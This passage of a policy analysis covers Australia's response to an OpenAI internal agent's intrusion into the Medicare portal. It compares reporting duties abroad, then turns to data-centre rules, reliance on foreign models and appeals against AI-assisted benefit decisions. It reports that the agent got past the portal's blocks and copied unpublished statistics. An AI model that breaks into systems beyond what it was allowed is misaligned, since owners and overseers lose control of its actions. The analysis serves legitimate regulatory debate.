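On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations of its rapid review and accepted them all. The Prime Minister's department had led the review with five other bodies, including the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Services Australia therefore helped to examine its own response. The government has kept the full report secret, apparently for national security reasons.

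Several recommendations concern AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the published text, gives three of them:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of AI safety problems such as misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including reports of near misses, for example by protecting companies that disclose them.
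- Recommendation 8 asks several departments and the police to consider changes to criminal law, including penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence.

Other recommendations address the government's own weaknesses. Agencies should get clearer instructions on when to report an incident and whom to tell, improve their response procedures and their staff's understanding of AI, and shut down or isolate systems that do not need an internet connection. The Medicare portal was ageing, and Gallagher has asked for its data to move to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site for open data. Following this advice may do as much good as any new duty on companies, because closing an old portal also keeps out criminals and foreign spies.

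Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to very little. The announcement on the same day went further on reporting. It promised to legislate six duties for companies that develop frontier AI, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

1. Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
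3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the Australian government of incidents "rapidly".
5. Maintain and publish a safety and security framework.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government plans to give more detail by the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027. Charlton said in September that he wanted bills in parliament before the end of the year, so the timetable has slipped. A wider parliamentary inquiry into AI may also influence the bill. It was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

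### How well the six duties fit the intrusion

The first and fourth duties fit this case best. A rule that covers development as well as deployment would apply to an internal agent that OpenAI never released. If OpenAI had used its new real-time alarm in June, it might have known about the break-in within hours. A duty to notify would then have given Services Australia the chance to fix the vulnerability the same week.

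A company's duties would depend largely on how the bill defines frontier AI. The announcement describes it as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". If the bill turns this into a threshold for computing power or test scores, a smaller model with internet access could break into an old portal without triggering any duty. The bill could instead require any developer whose system enters someone else's computer without permission to tell the owner, whatever the size of the model. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, could still apply only to the largest companies.

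The law would cover companies that wish to operate in Australia. That would give the government leverage over OpenAI, which has many Australian customers, but little over a foreign developer that sells nothing there, even though that developer's agents can reach Australian websites just as easily.

Independent evaluation means testing by a body that did not build the model, which for Australia would be the AI Safety Institute. Evaluation can show whether a model tends to look for ways around a refusal. Evaluators could build a simple test from the Medicare case by giving an agent a research task, putting the answer behind a barrier, and seeing whether it stops. But an evaluator who saw only the finished product would have missed the agent in that case, which was an internal version without the public safeguards. Evaluators would need access to models during development and to the settings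 the company uses in its own tests.

The institute also needs people who can do this work. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, the professional body for technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan. The society wants minimum qualifications for anyone who evaluates high-risk models or investigates AI incidents. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, objected that the regulator would be effective only if Australia took part in the frontier AI supply chain, for instance by hosting the training of models (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). Hosting might give inspectors easier access, but a regulator can also demand test results as a condition of selling in the country, even if no models are trained there.

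### The same intrusion under other rules

Several other governments already have rules or agreements on incidents involving frontier AI. None of them clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

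If the portal had belonged to an EU member state, the EU's AI Act might still not have covered the incident. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent with access to the open internet looks more like a real-world test than a laboratory one, but OpenAI could dispute that. The Act also defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying aggregate statistics and leaving a test file behind probably meets none of these criteria. If the agent had copied patient records, the case for a breach of fundamental rights would have been strong.

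The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories, including OpenAI, must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. If this breach counted as serious, OpenAI's report was due around 17 August, 24 days before the company sent its email. The Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026, about ten days before OpenAI found the intrusion.

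California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 27 August. However, the law defines these incidents narrowly. They are theft of a model's weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

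The Medicare intrusion met none of these conditions. The agent bypassed the portal's blocks, not OpenAI's monitoring, and hurt nobody. SB 53 is unusual in requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but it was written for disasters and does not cover a small break-in, even one that is an early sign of how a disaster might begin. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

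Companies signed the **White House Accord**, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, after the intrusion had become public. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could ask why an internal agent had unsupervised access to the internet, so the Accord might help prevent another break-in. The commitments with deadlines do not include telling a foreign government about a break-in.

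Six countries and ten companies, again including OpenAI, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration comes closest to a promise that would fit the Medicare case, but it sets no deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

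| Rules | In effect when OpenAI found the intrusion? | Would they cover it? | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Doubtful | Five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and national authorities |
| SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| White House Accord | No | No notification duty among the dated commitments | None | Does not apply |
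| Paris Call | No | Perhaps | None | Presumably other signatories |
| Australia's planned law | No | Probably | "Rapidly" | The Australian government |

The two binding regimes require companies to report to a regulator, which could be on another continent from the victim. A report to the AI Office in Brussels would not have closed the hole in the Medicare portal unless an official there had passed it on. A good law would require the same two-step notice as a good contract, with an early warning to the system's owner and a full account to the regulator. It would also name, for each government, an address that someone monitors at all hours. Australia would have to provide that address itself, since the mailbox OpenAI used was not monitored around the clock.

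The law would also need to specify when the reporting period starts. If it starts only once a company has "validated" an incident, OpenAI's 29 days might have been lawful under a two-day deadline. Starting it when staff have good reason to suspect an intrusion would lead to some false alarms, which would take an agency a few hours to check.

### Should failing to prevent an intrusion be a crime?

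Under the offence the review proposed, a company would be guilty if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew about the bribe.

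An offence of this kind would remove the obstacle that intent posed in the Medicare case. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that the heads of AI companies should be criminally liable, because it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. SB 53's $1 million limit on fines supports his point, though the EU's limit of 3% of turnover is a much more serious threat.

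The result for OpenAI would still be uncertain. A prosecutor would point out that the company gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet and had no alarm in place to monitor it. OpenAI could reply that the Medicare intrusion may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). It could add that the intrusion happened a month before the Hugging Face break-in showed how far agents might go. That defence would be weak for any intrusion after July 2026. A court would also have to decide whether reading unpublished totals, in an incident the prime minister called minor, counts as harmful conduct.

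One objection to threatening executives with prison is that it could discourage AI companies from building data centres and training models in Australia, which the government wants them to do, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. The summary gives no evidence that any company has changed its plans for this reason, and the offence in the review's published proposal applies to companies, which cannot be imprisoned.

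A more serious objection is that criminal liability could discourage reporting. OpenAI found the intrusion by searching its own records, and apparently nobody else would have found it. If a report could lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers might advise it to search less thoroughly, or to spend longer on "validation" before writing anything down. Companies learn of their agents' misconduct before anyone else, so a law that makes them reluctant to look would remove the main source of evidence.

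OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory reporting in October, before the government published the proposal for a criminal offence, so their support for reporting does not imply support for the offence. In November OpenAI said it was studying the recommendations and would work with the government on the legislation.

Recommendation 4 suggests an answer to the reporting problem. Australian law already limits how officials can use information that an organisation shares with the Signals Directorate about a cyber attack, so that organisations can ask for help without handing evidence to a regulator. The government could extend these limits to cover AI companies that report on time. HeadTopics expects prompt reporters to get some protection, although Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of the six duties did not mention any.

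The protection should cover a company's report but not the conduct it describes. If a company warned Services Australia within two days, its warning could not be used against it in court, but investigators could still obtain the agent's records by other legal means. A company that stayed silent for a month would have no protection, and the silence itself could be an offence. That offence would be much easier to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps, because a prosecutor would need only the date staff recorded the intrusion and the date the company emailed Services Australia.

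## What do governments require of data centres, and how far can they rely on foreign models?

The Australian law that would make AI companies report break-ins is also due to set rules for data centres, which house the computers that run their models. When a benefits office sends a payslip to a model, the computer that processes it may be in another country or belong to a foreign company. Governments can set conditions for data centres on their own soil, but they have much less control over the models that run in them.

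### Australia's five expectations

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (23 March 2026) describes how ministers want companies to build or expand data centres. It applies to sites that rent space to many customers, cloud companies' very large sites, and "AI factories" devoted to AI computing. It does not apply to small local sites or to organisations' on-premises server rooms, presumably including those of ministries.

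The expectation on the national interest covers security, relations with neighbours and data sovereignty. The document does not define data sovereignty, which usually means that a country can control data about its people and institutions under its own law. Operators are expected to protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions, and let only authorised people into the building and its systems. The document does not require them to keep data in Australia or to be Australian companies. A company that rents out space can control who enters the building, but it can't see what a tenant's software does with a medical file. Data Centres Australia, the industry association, warned that the wording could blur the division of responsibility between operators and tenants, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australian data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026).

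Australia expects data centre developers to secure new clean generation or storage to offset the electricity their sites use, pay their share of the cost of power lines, and be able to use less power when demand peaks. Data centres take about 2% of the electricity on Australia's grid, and the government expects 6% by 2030, according to SBS's *The government has set out new expectations for resource-hungry data centres*. The share is higher where data centres cluster. Noroozinejad's *Australia has set new expectations for AI data centres* cites a report that Sydney's data centres already use 4% of the grid electricity in New South Wales and could use 11% by 2030.

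A data centre developer should use efficient cooling, take recycled or other non-drinking water where possible, pay its share of the cost of pipes, plan for drought and report its water use. Data Centres Australia says the industry uses about 0.04% of the country's water. Noroozinejad cites an estimate that data centres will take 15–20% of Sydney's supply by 2035. Both could be right, because the first figure covers the whole country today and the second is a forecast for one city.

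Operators should also create secure, well-paid jobs and train workers, for example through apprenticeships. ECD Online's *ETU responds to govt's data centre expectations* (2026) reports that the electricians' union welcomed this. However, Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) notes that large sites may take electricians away from other work in the short run.

Under the last expectation, which concerns local research, large computing providers should give start-ups, innovative small businesses, researchers and not-for-profits access to their machines "on favourable terms", place engineers in Australia and buy from local suppliers. In *Australia's expectations for data centres*, Hickin (2026), who heads the government's National AI Centre, calls this perhaps the most direct benefit for Australian businesses. But the expectation sets no price or quantity, so a small discount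 might be enough. Public bodies are not among the listed beneficiaries, so an agency that wanted to run its own model would have to pay the ordinary price.

### What happens to a developer that ignores them

The expectations are a policy, and companies are not fined for ignoring them. The incentive to follow them is that federal regulators will prioritise assessing the proposals that fit best, and will not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that fit badly. Resilience and national security also count in the assessments.

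Some of the expectations repeat existing duties. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) note in *Great expectations* that the National Electricity Rules already make data centres pay connection costs and the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act already covers data protection. They add that the policy seems to cover the infrastructure but not the AI that runs on it. A data centre could therefore meet every expectation while hosting a model that wrongly refuses disability claims.

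The law firm Gilbert + Tobin considers the expectations "effectively mandatory", because projects that neglect power, water, security and local capability are unlikely to progress. That may be true of projects that need a major federal approval. But the states and territories control planning permission, so a developer that needs little from the federal government loses little by ignoring the expectations. Priority also helps only before construction, and the policy contains no penalty for an operator that later breaks its promises.

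Environmental groups wanted the expectations to go further. The Australian Conservation Foundation called them "a vague policy intervention" and regretted that they lacked specifics on where to build, according to Sustainability Matters' *Data centres must face strict rules on energy and water, says ACF* (2026). WWF-Australia (2026) asked for enforceable federal and state rules, and Greenpeace Australia Pacific's *Australia must not follow dystopian US style data centre path* (2026) called the policy "seriously inadequate".

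Data Centres Australia broadly welcomed the efficiency rule but objected to its exemption for server rooms on an organisation's own premises. By its figures, these hold about 80% of Australia's computing capacity and can be up to 67% less energy-efficient than commercial sites. Its members would gain if customers moved their machines to commercial sites, but the objection is still reasonable, because a rule that exempts most computing capacity will miss much of the waste.

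The industry also disagrees about who pays for grid upgrades. The association says its members cover the full cost of connecting, including upgrades further up the network, so households pay nothing. Andrew Sjoquist, who runs the data centre company WinDC, says a large constant load in a crowded area can trigger further upgrades whose costs everyone shares. He has an interest too, because his company builds in the regions, next to wind and solar farms. A regulator could settle this by publishing the network costs before and after each large connection.

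### The binding rules planned for 2027

The voluntary approach lasted less than four months. In his July speech on national AI standards, Albanese announced mandatory rules that would require large data centres to be "net-generators", putting as much power into the grid as they use (Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). These standards would replace the voluntary expectations, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres*.

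Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented in August 2026 when energy ministers agreed to make data centres offset their demand with new renewable and backup supply (Mallesons, *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026*, 2026). On 26 August the heads of Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to develop consistent standards (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, 2026). But Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that the plan will not force Queensland or the Northern Territory to require renewable energy. A developer that prefers gas or coal may therefore build there.

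A consultation paper in September proposed three tiers, based on a site's eventual power connection. Sites below 30 megawatts would be exempt, those from 30 to 100 would have basic duties still to be decided, and those above 100 would have substantial ones. Companies with several sites totalling 150 megawatts or more would also fall into the top tier.

The thresholds exempt most existing data centres. Australia has 163 data centres with a combined capacity of 1.6 gigawatts, or about 10 megawatts each on average, and only four exceed 100 megawatts, according to Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney*. Another 52 of that size are in the pipeline, so the rules will mainly affect data centres that have not been built yet.

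The energy duty is considerable for a large site. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to match that. The match would hold only over the year, because at night the data centre would still draw on whatever plants are running, which in much of Australia means coal or gas. The proposal therefore also asks large sites to manage their use at peak times. It would let them buy renewable certificates on the open market, which can come from existing wind farms, so any new supply would come mainly from the separate duty to bring forward new generation.

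Business groups fear that these measures will drive investors away. The Queenslander's *Don’t scare off data centre investment* (2026) reports the Business Council's view that developers already engage well with local communities. So far the figures don't show a retreat. In the six months from April, after the expectations came out, the industry's own forecast of capacity in 2030 rose from 3.2 to 3.9 gigawatts. The pipeline grew in Melbourne but shrank in Sydney, which the industry blames on a lack of power as well as policy. Binding rules could have a different effect from voluntary ones.

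A parliamentary committee has since proposed going further and licensing large data centres. Its final report does not specify who would need a licence or who would issue it, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants the government to consider reserving some of the computing capacity in major projects for public-interest uses, which would fill the gap for public bodies.

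### What local storage settles

Ministers often present data centres on Australian soil as a matter of sovereignty. In the Australian Government's announcement of the expectations, industry minister Tim Ayres said that onshore infrastructure ensures "Australian data benefits Australians – not offshore jurisdictions". The September consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), says that sovereign AI capability relies on secure onshore data centres. It may well do so, but a public body that uses a foreign model has four separate things to find out:

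- where its data is stored;
- which country's law reaches the provider;
- who can switch the service off;
- who can change the model.

An Australian benefits office that kept its files in a Canberra data centre but summarised them with Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, could have lost access to the model in June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply (Mondaq, 2026, *License To Model*) and no specific details of its security concern (The Jerusalem Post, *US bans Anthropic from exporting most advanced AI systems to other countries*).

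Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, so the benefits office would probably have gone without the model for at least two weeks, even though its files would have been in Canberra.

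Hosting Fable 5 in Canberra would not have solved the legal problem either, because the order covered access by foreign persons anywhere and transfers within a foreign country. Lawyers writing for Mondaq call this use of export law novel. A court might have narrowed it, but not within 90 minutes.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can also require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the company keeps the data abroad. The office could encrypt its files and hold the only keys. That would protect the files in storage, but the model normally has to read them unencrypted to summarise them.

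The case for relying on American models is that such orders are rare, American companies want foreign customers, and a close ally will seldom cut off a benefits office on purpose. But it can happen unintentionally. In June, Australia lost access because of a security scare that had nothing to do with Australia, and the parliamentary committee recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect access even from close allies. The Pentagon had six months to switch after President Trump's February order against Anthropic, but foreign users of Fable 5 had no notice.

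### Four ways to host a model

Data can stay in the country under all four of the options below, so the table leaves storage out.

| Option | Foreign law that can interfere | Who can switch it off | Who can change the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model under contract | That of the supplier's home country | The supplier, or its government | The supplier | A fee per user or per request |
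| Foreign model on the state's own servers | The same, through export licences | The state, though updates may stop | The supplier makes new versions, and the state decides whether to install them | The fee, plus hardware and testing |
| Open-weight model run by the state | Little, once the state has a copy | The state | The state | Hardware and specialist staff |
| National model | Mainly export controls on chips | The state | The state | All of these, plus training |

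A contract with a foreign company gives a government immediate access to the strongest models without requiring it to have its own machines. Exit clauses help if the supplier raises its price, but no contract can override an export order. A government can limit the damage by sending requests through a gateway it controls, as the UAE plans to, or through its own platform, like Japan's Gennai, so that staff keep the same tool when the model behind it changes.

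A supplier cannot switch off a foreign model that runs on the state's own servers, as was the case under the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic. But few governments have the Pentagon's bargaining power, and a company that hands over its model, its most valuable asset, takes a large risk of theft. If an order like June's came, the state's copy would still work, but the state might be using it without a licence and would get no security fixes.

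An open-weight model removes most of this risk, because nobody can recall a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. The ministry can keep one version for years, so its tests stay valid. The loss in quality is now small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap varies by skill, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity. A model as good as last summer's best is probably enough for sorting payslips.

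The remaining difficulty is the money and staff a government needs to run the models itself. Suppose it needs ten servers at $400,000 each, replaced every four years, and fifteen engineers and security staff at $150,000 a year. With about $175,000 for electricity, the total is $3.4 million a year. If a commercial assistant costs $25 per user a month, the government would break even at about 11,400 users. These figures are illustrative, and agents that work for hours would need many more servers. Staff make up two thirds of the cost in this example, and a small country needs nearly as many of them as a large one. The government must also do work the supplier used to do, such as watching for misuse. Some governments will hesitate to use Chinese models for public decisions. Running them on an isolated network stops data from leaving but does not remove any bias the developer trained into them.

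A national model gives a state more control, because the state can choose and publish the training data. Switzerland's federal universities released one, Apertus, in 2025. A national model requires continued spending, because it falls behind within months if nobody retrains it. The Australian committee recommended the cheaper option of supporting work to adapt open-weight models to local needs.

The European Union is spending mainly on computing power. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans to build seven very large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. She said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The centres could let European companies train large models without renting American machines. They would not by themselves produce a model as good as Claude, and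 they will probably depend on chips designed by American companies, which Washington can also restrict.

Governments have more experience replacing foreign office software than foreign AI. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft's programs with open-source ones, and in 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes. Its digital ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on the remaining migration. That looks like a quick return, but it leaves out earlier spending and the time staff lost learning the new programs. About a fifth of the workplaces outside the tax administration had still not switched their office programs, largely because they used specialised software that depended on Microsoft's.

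AI agents could create the same kind of dependence. A benefits office might not detect it by running old claims through a rival model once a year, but switching off its main model for a day would show which claims are no longer processed.

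## How can people learn that AI was used and challenge the result?

Suppose the benefits office refuses the woman's claim for help with her rent after an AI agent drafted the decision. To get a mistake corrected, she may need to learn that AI was involved, get a reason for the refusal, reach an official with the power to change the decision and, if that fails, appeal to someone outside the office. Many governments had appeal tribunals long before they had AI, but telling people that AI played a part in a decision is newer and much less common.

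### Finding out that AI was involved

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires them to announce when a system makes or helps make a decision, except for systems with the least impact. Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a similar duty for high-risk systems, but it has been postponed to December 2027. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

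The British government relies mainly on a public register. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments and the public bodies attached to them must publish a record of each tool in scope, describing how it works and how it affects decisions. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), compiled by the legal charity Public Law Project, had already listed 55 government tools by October 2023.

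The official count had reached 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had met a target to publish records for every tool they had identified by March 2025. But that target excluded their associated public bodies and any tool identified later, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Local councils are outside the mandatory scheme. A register also cannot capture unofficial use. For example, Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described council staff secretly putting case notes into ChatGPT.

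The campaign organisation Open Rights Group says the Home Office uses AI in asylum and migration cases with almost no public disclosure, and cites national security when it refuses information requests. The department replied that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that it plans to publish updated results on its tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

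Even a complete register describes tools rather than individual cases, so the woman could read about the benefits office's agent and still not know whether it was used on her file. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Digital Governance Story* reports that people consulted about the British register thought specialists should examine such information on their behalf. That is a good reason to have a register, but she still needs her refusal letter to name the tool and link to its record.

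Other governments publish different things:

- **The Netherlands** has a central Algorithm Register, backed by its Open Government Act. Public bodies also have a standard method for assessing how an algorithm affects fundamental rights before they use it.
- **Canada** has a federal AI Register, which the government itself labels a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version. Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* shows why it matters to applicants, since the immigration department uses AI to speed up routine, low-risk applications for work permits and passports.
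- **Scotland** requires public bodies to use its own register, which accepts comments from the public, according to Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*.
- **Australia** has its federal agencies publish a statement about their use of AI instead of a record for each tool.

The Australian statements change often, and ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline* records 436 changes with their exact wording. Austrade, the trade promotion agency, once described a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with a limited number of users. Its revised statement says all staff have Copilot. The agency adds that it does not use AI in ways that significantly affect the public "without human review". An exporter cannot tell from the statement whether AI helped assess her application.

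### How governments treat their own AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. Researchers in 135 countries answered detailed questionnaires about laws, policies and projects between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team checked the evidence. The index combines 38 indicators in five equally weighted areas, including AI in public services. Within each area, government policy counts for 60%, conditions such as the rule of law for 30%, and the work of civil society groups for 10%. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights. The researchers found such evidence in 35 countries.

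Governments are much more willing to regulate other people's AI than to disclose their own. Of the countries assessed, 58% had a framework on AI transparency, the highest share for any policy indicator, but only 18%, or about 24 countries, required disclosure of government systems, the lowest share. The average overall score was about 35 out of 100.

The 18% measures whether a country has rules, not whether its register is complete. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty also depends on what journalists and campaigners can find out, so an open government may lose points that a secretive one keeps. Britain's foreign ministry and the Canadian government helped fund the index, which praises Canada's directive. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it does not make the praise wrong.

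### Getting a reason

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a public body or company bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

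A taxpayer whom AI selects for an audit probably cannot use the right, because audit selection is not on the high-risk list. The woman has to ask for an explanation, so she first has to know or suspect that AI was involved. The right does not oblige anyone to change the decision, and other laws can restrict it. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU partly postponed, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so claimants presumably cannot use it before December 2027.

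Until then, Europeans have the General Data Protection Regulation. When a fully automated decision has significant effects, it gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, to human intervention and to contest the result. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied and cannot simply hand over a complex formula. These rights do not apply when a person really makes the final decision.

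Colombia goes further on paper, with a directive that provides for access to a government system's source code or a meaningful explanation. Adams and colleagues describe this directive, Joint Directive 007 of 2025, as binding. Source code would have exposed Robodebt's averaging but would reveal little about a frontier model.

When asked in November 2025 how officials can explain decisions made with a supplier's proprietary model, a British minister pointed to the transparency records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Those records explain the tool but not why it led to this woman being refused.

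Because a model can write a convincing letter for a wrong decision, the office should take the reason stated in the letter from the audit log. A useful letter would tell the recipient that her March income was above the limit, that the figure came from a particular payslip, that an AI agent read the payslip, and whom to call if the figure is wrong. She could check all of this without understanding the model.

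### Reaching someone who can change the decision

Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision for systems in its two highest impact levels. Other countries rely on the affected person to object. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people request human intervention in a fully automated decision, and the Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets them object to automated processing and appeal to a regulator or a court. Adams and colleagues list both laws as binding. Across all countries and topics, however, they found evidence in only 55% of cases that governments were carrying out their frameworks.

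British benefit appeals provide a longer record, although their rules were not written for AI. A claimant must normally ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider before appealing to an independent tribunal. For reviews of existing awards of Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, between April 2020 and March 2025, the department changed its decision before the hearing in 48% of appeals. New evidence probably explains some of these changes, but in many cases an official had the power to correct the decision earlier and did so only after the claimant appealed.

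Claimants won 58% of the cases decided at a tribunal hearing between October and December 2025, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly October to December 2025*. The tribunal decides afresh whether the person is entitled to the money, so it can correct an AI system's mistake even if nobody knows that AI was involved. This makes it the most robust of the four protections, but it is slow. *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*, from the claimants' website Benefits and Work, put the wait at about eight months in early 2026.

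A tribunal offers less protection when AI only chooses whom to investigate. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the DWP is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes. The department says staff will make all the decisions. Someone the model selects unfairly, but whose payment does not change, presumably has no decision to appeal. As with tax audits, only published rates for each group would show the unfairness.

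### Why British benefit appeals are rising

People can also use AI to write their claims and appeals. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore says benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since the first specialised AI tools for claimants appeared in 2022. The recent increase is steeper. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year before, and its last row comes from *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly April to June 2026*.

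| Quarter | Appeals received | Appeals dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | Up 12% | Down 26% |
| January to March 2026 | Up 32%, to 45,000 | Down 6%, to 28,000 |
| April to June 2026 | Up 55% | Up 9% |

These figures do not show that AI caused the rise. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly January to March 2026* (2026) reports an increase of only 10% for the whole year to March. Since the last two quarters were strong, appeals must have been roughly flat in the first half of the year, three years after the tools appeared. The timing fits the spread of more capable AI agents at the end of 2025, but it also fits a change in how the department makes decisions.

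*Personal Independence Payment* (2026) counted 4 million recipients in England and Wales in April, 2% more than three months earlier. That growth is too slow to explain a 55% rise on its own. A better test would compare appeals with the number of refusals and reductions, since people appeal against those decisions.

Benefits and Work attributes the rise in early 2026 mainly to PIP, where appeals grew by 24% and made up 61% of the total. But by those figures, PIP accounts for only about half of the increase. All other appeals grew by roughly 47%, so a cause specific to disability benefits cannot fully explain the rise.

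Success rates could help show whether chatbots are producing many hopeless appeals, since claimants should then win less often. They won 60% of hearings in early 2026, against 59% a year earlier, but with an eight-month wait, most of those cases began before the sharpest rise. The queue has also grown partly because the tribunal dealt with 14% fewer cases in the year to March.

Employment tribunals offer stronger evidence because judges can see the drafting. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise*, applications for interim relief, an emergency order to keep paying a dismissed worker, rose from about 20 a year in Great Britain to about 20 a month at each regional office. One health service employee used a chatbot to draft a 282-page claim with 67 allegations, then said he would rely on about a tenth of them. But solicitors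 also point to a new employment law as a cause of the rise.

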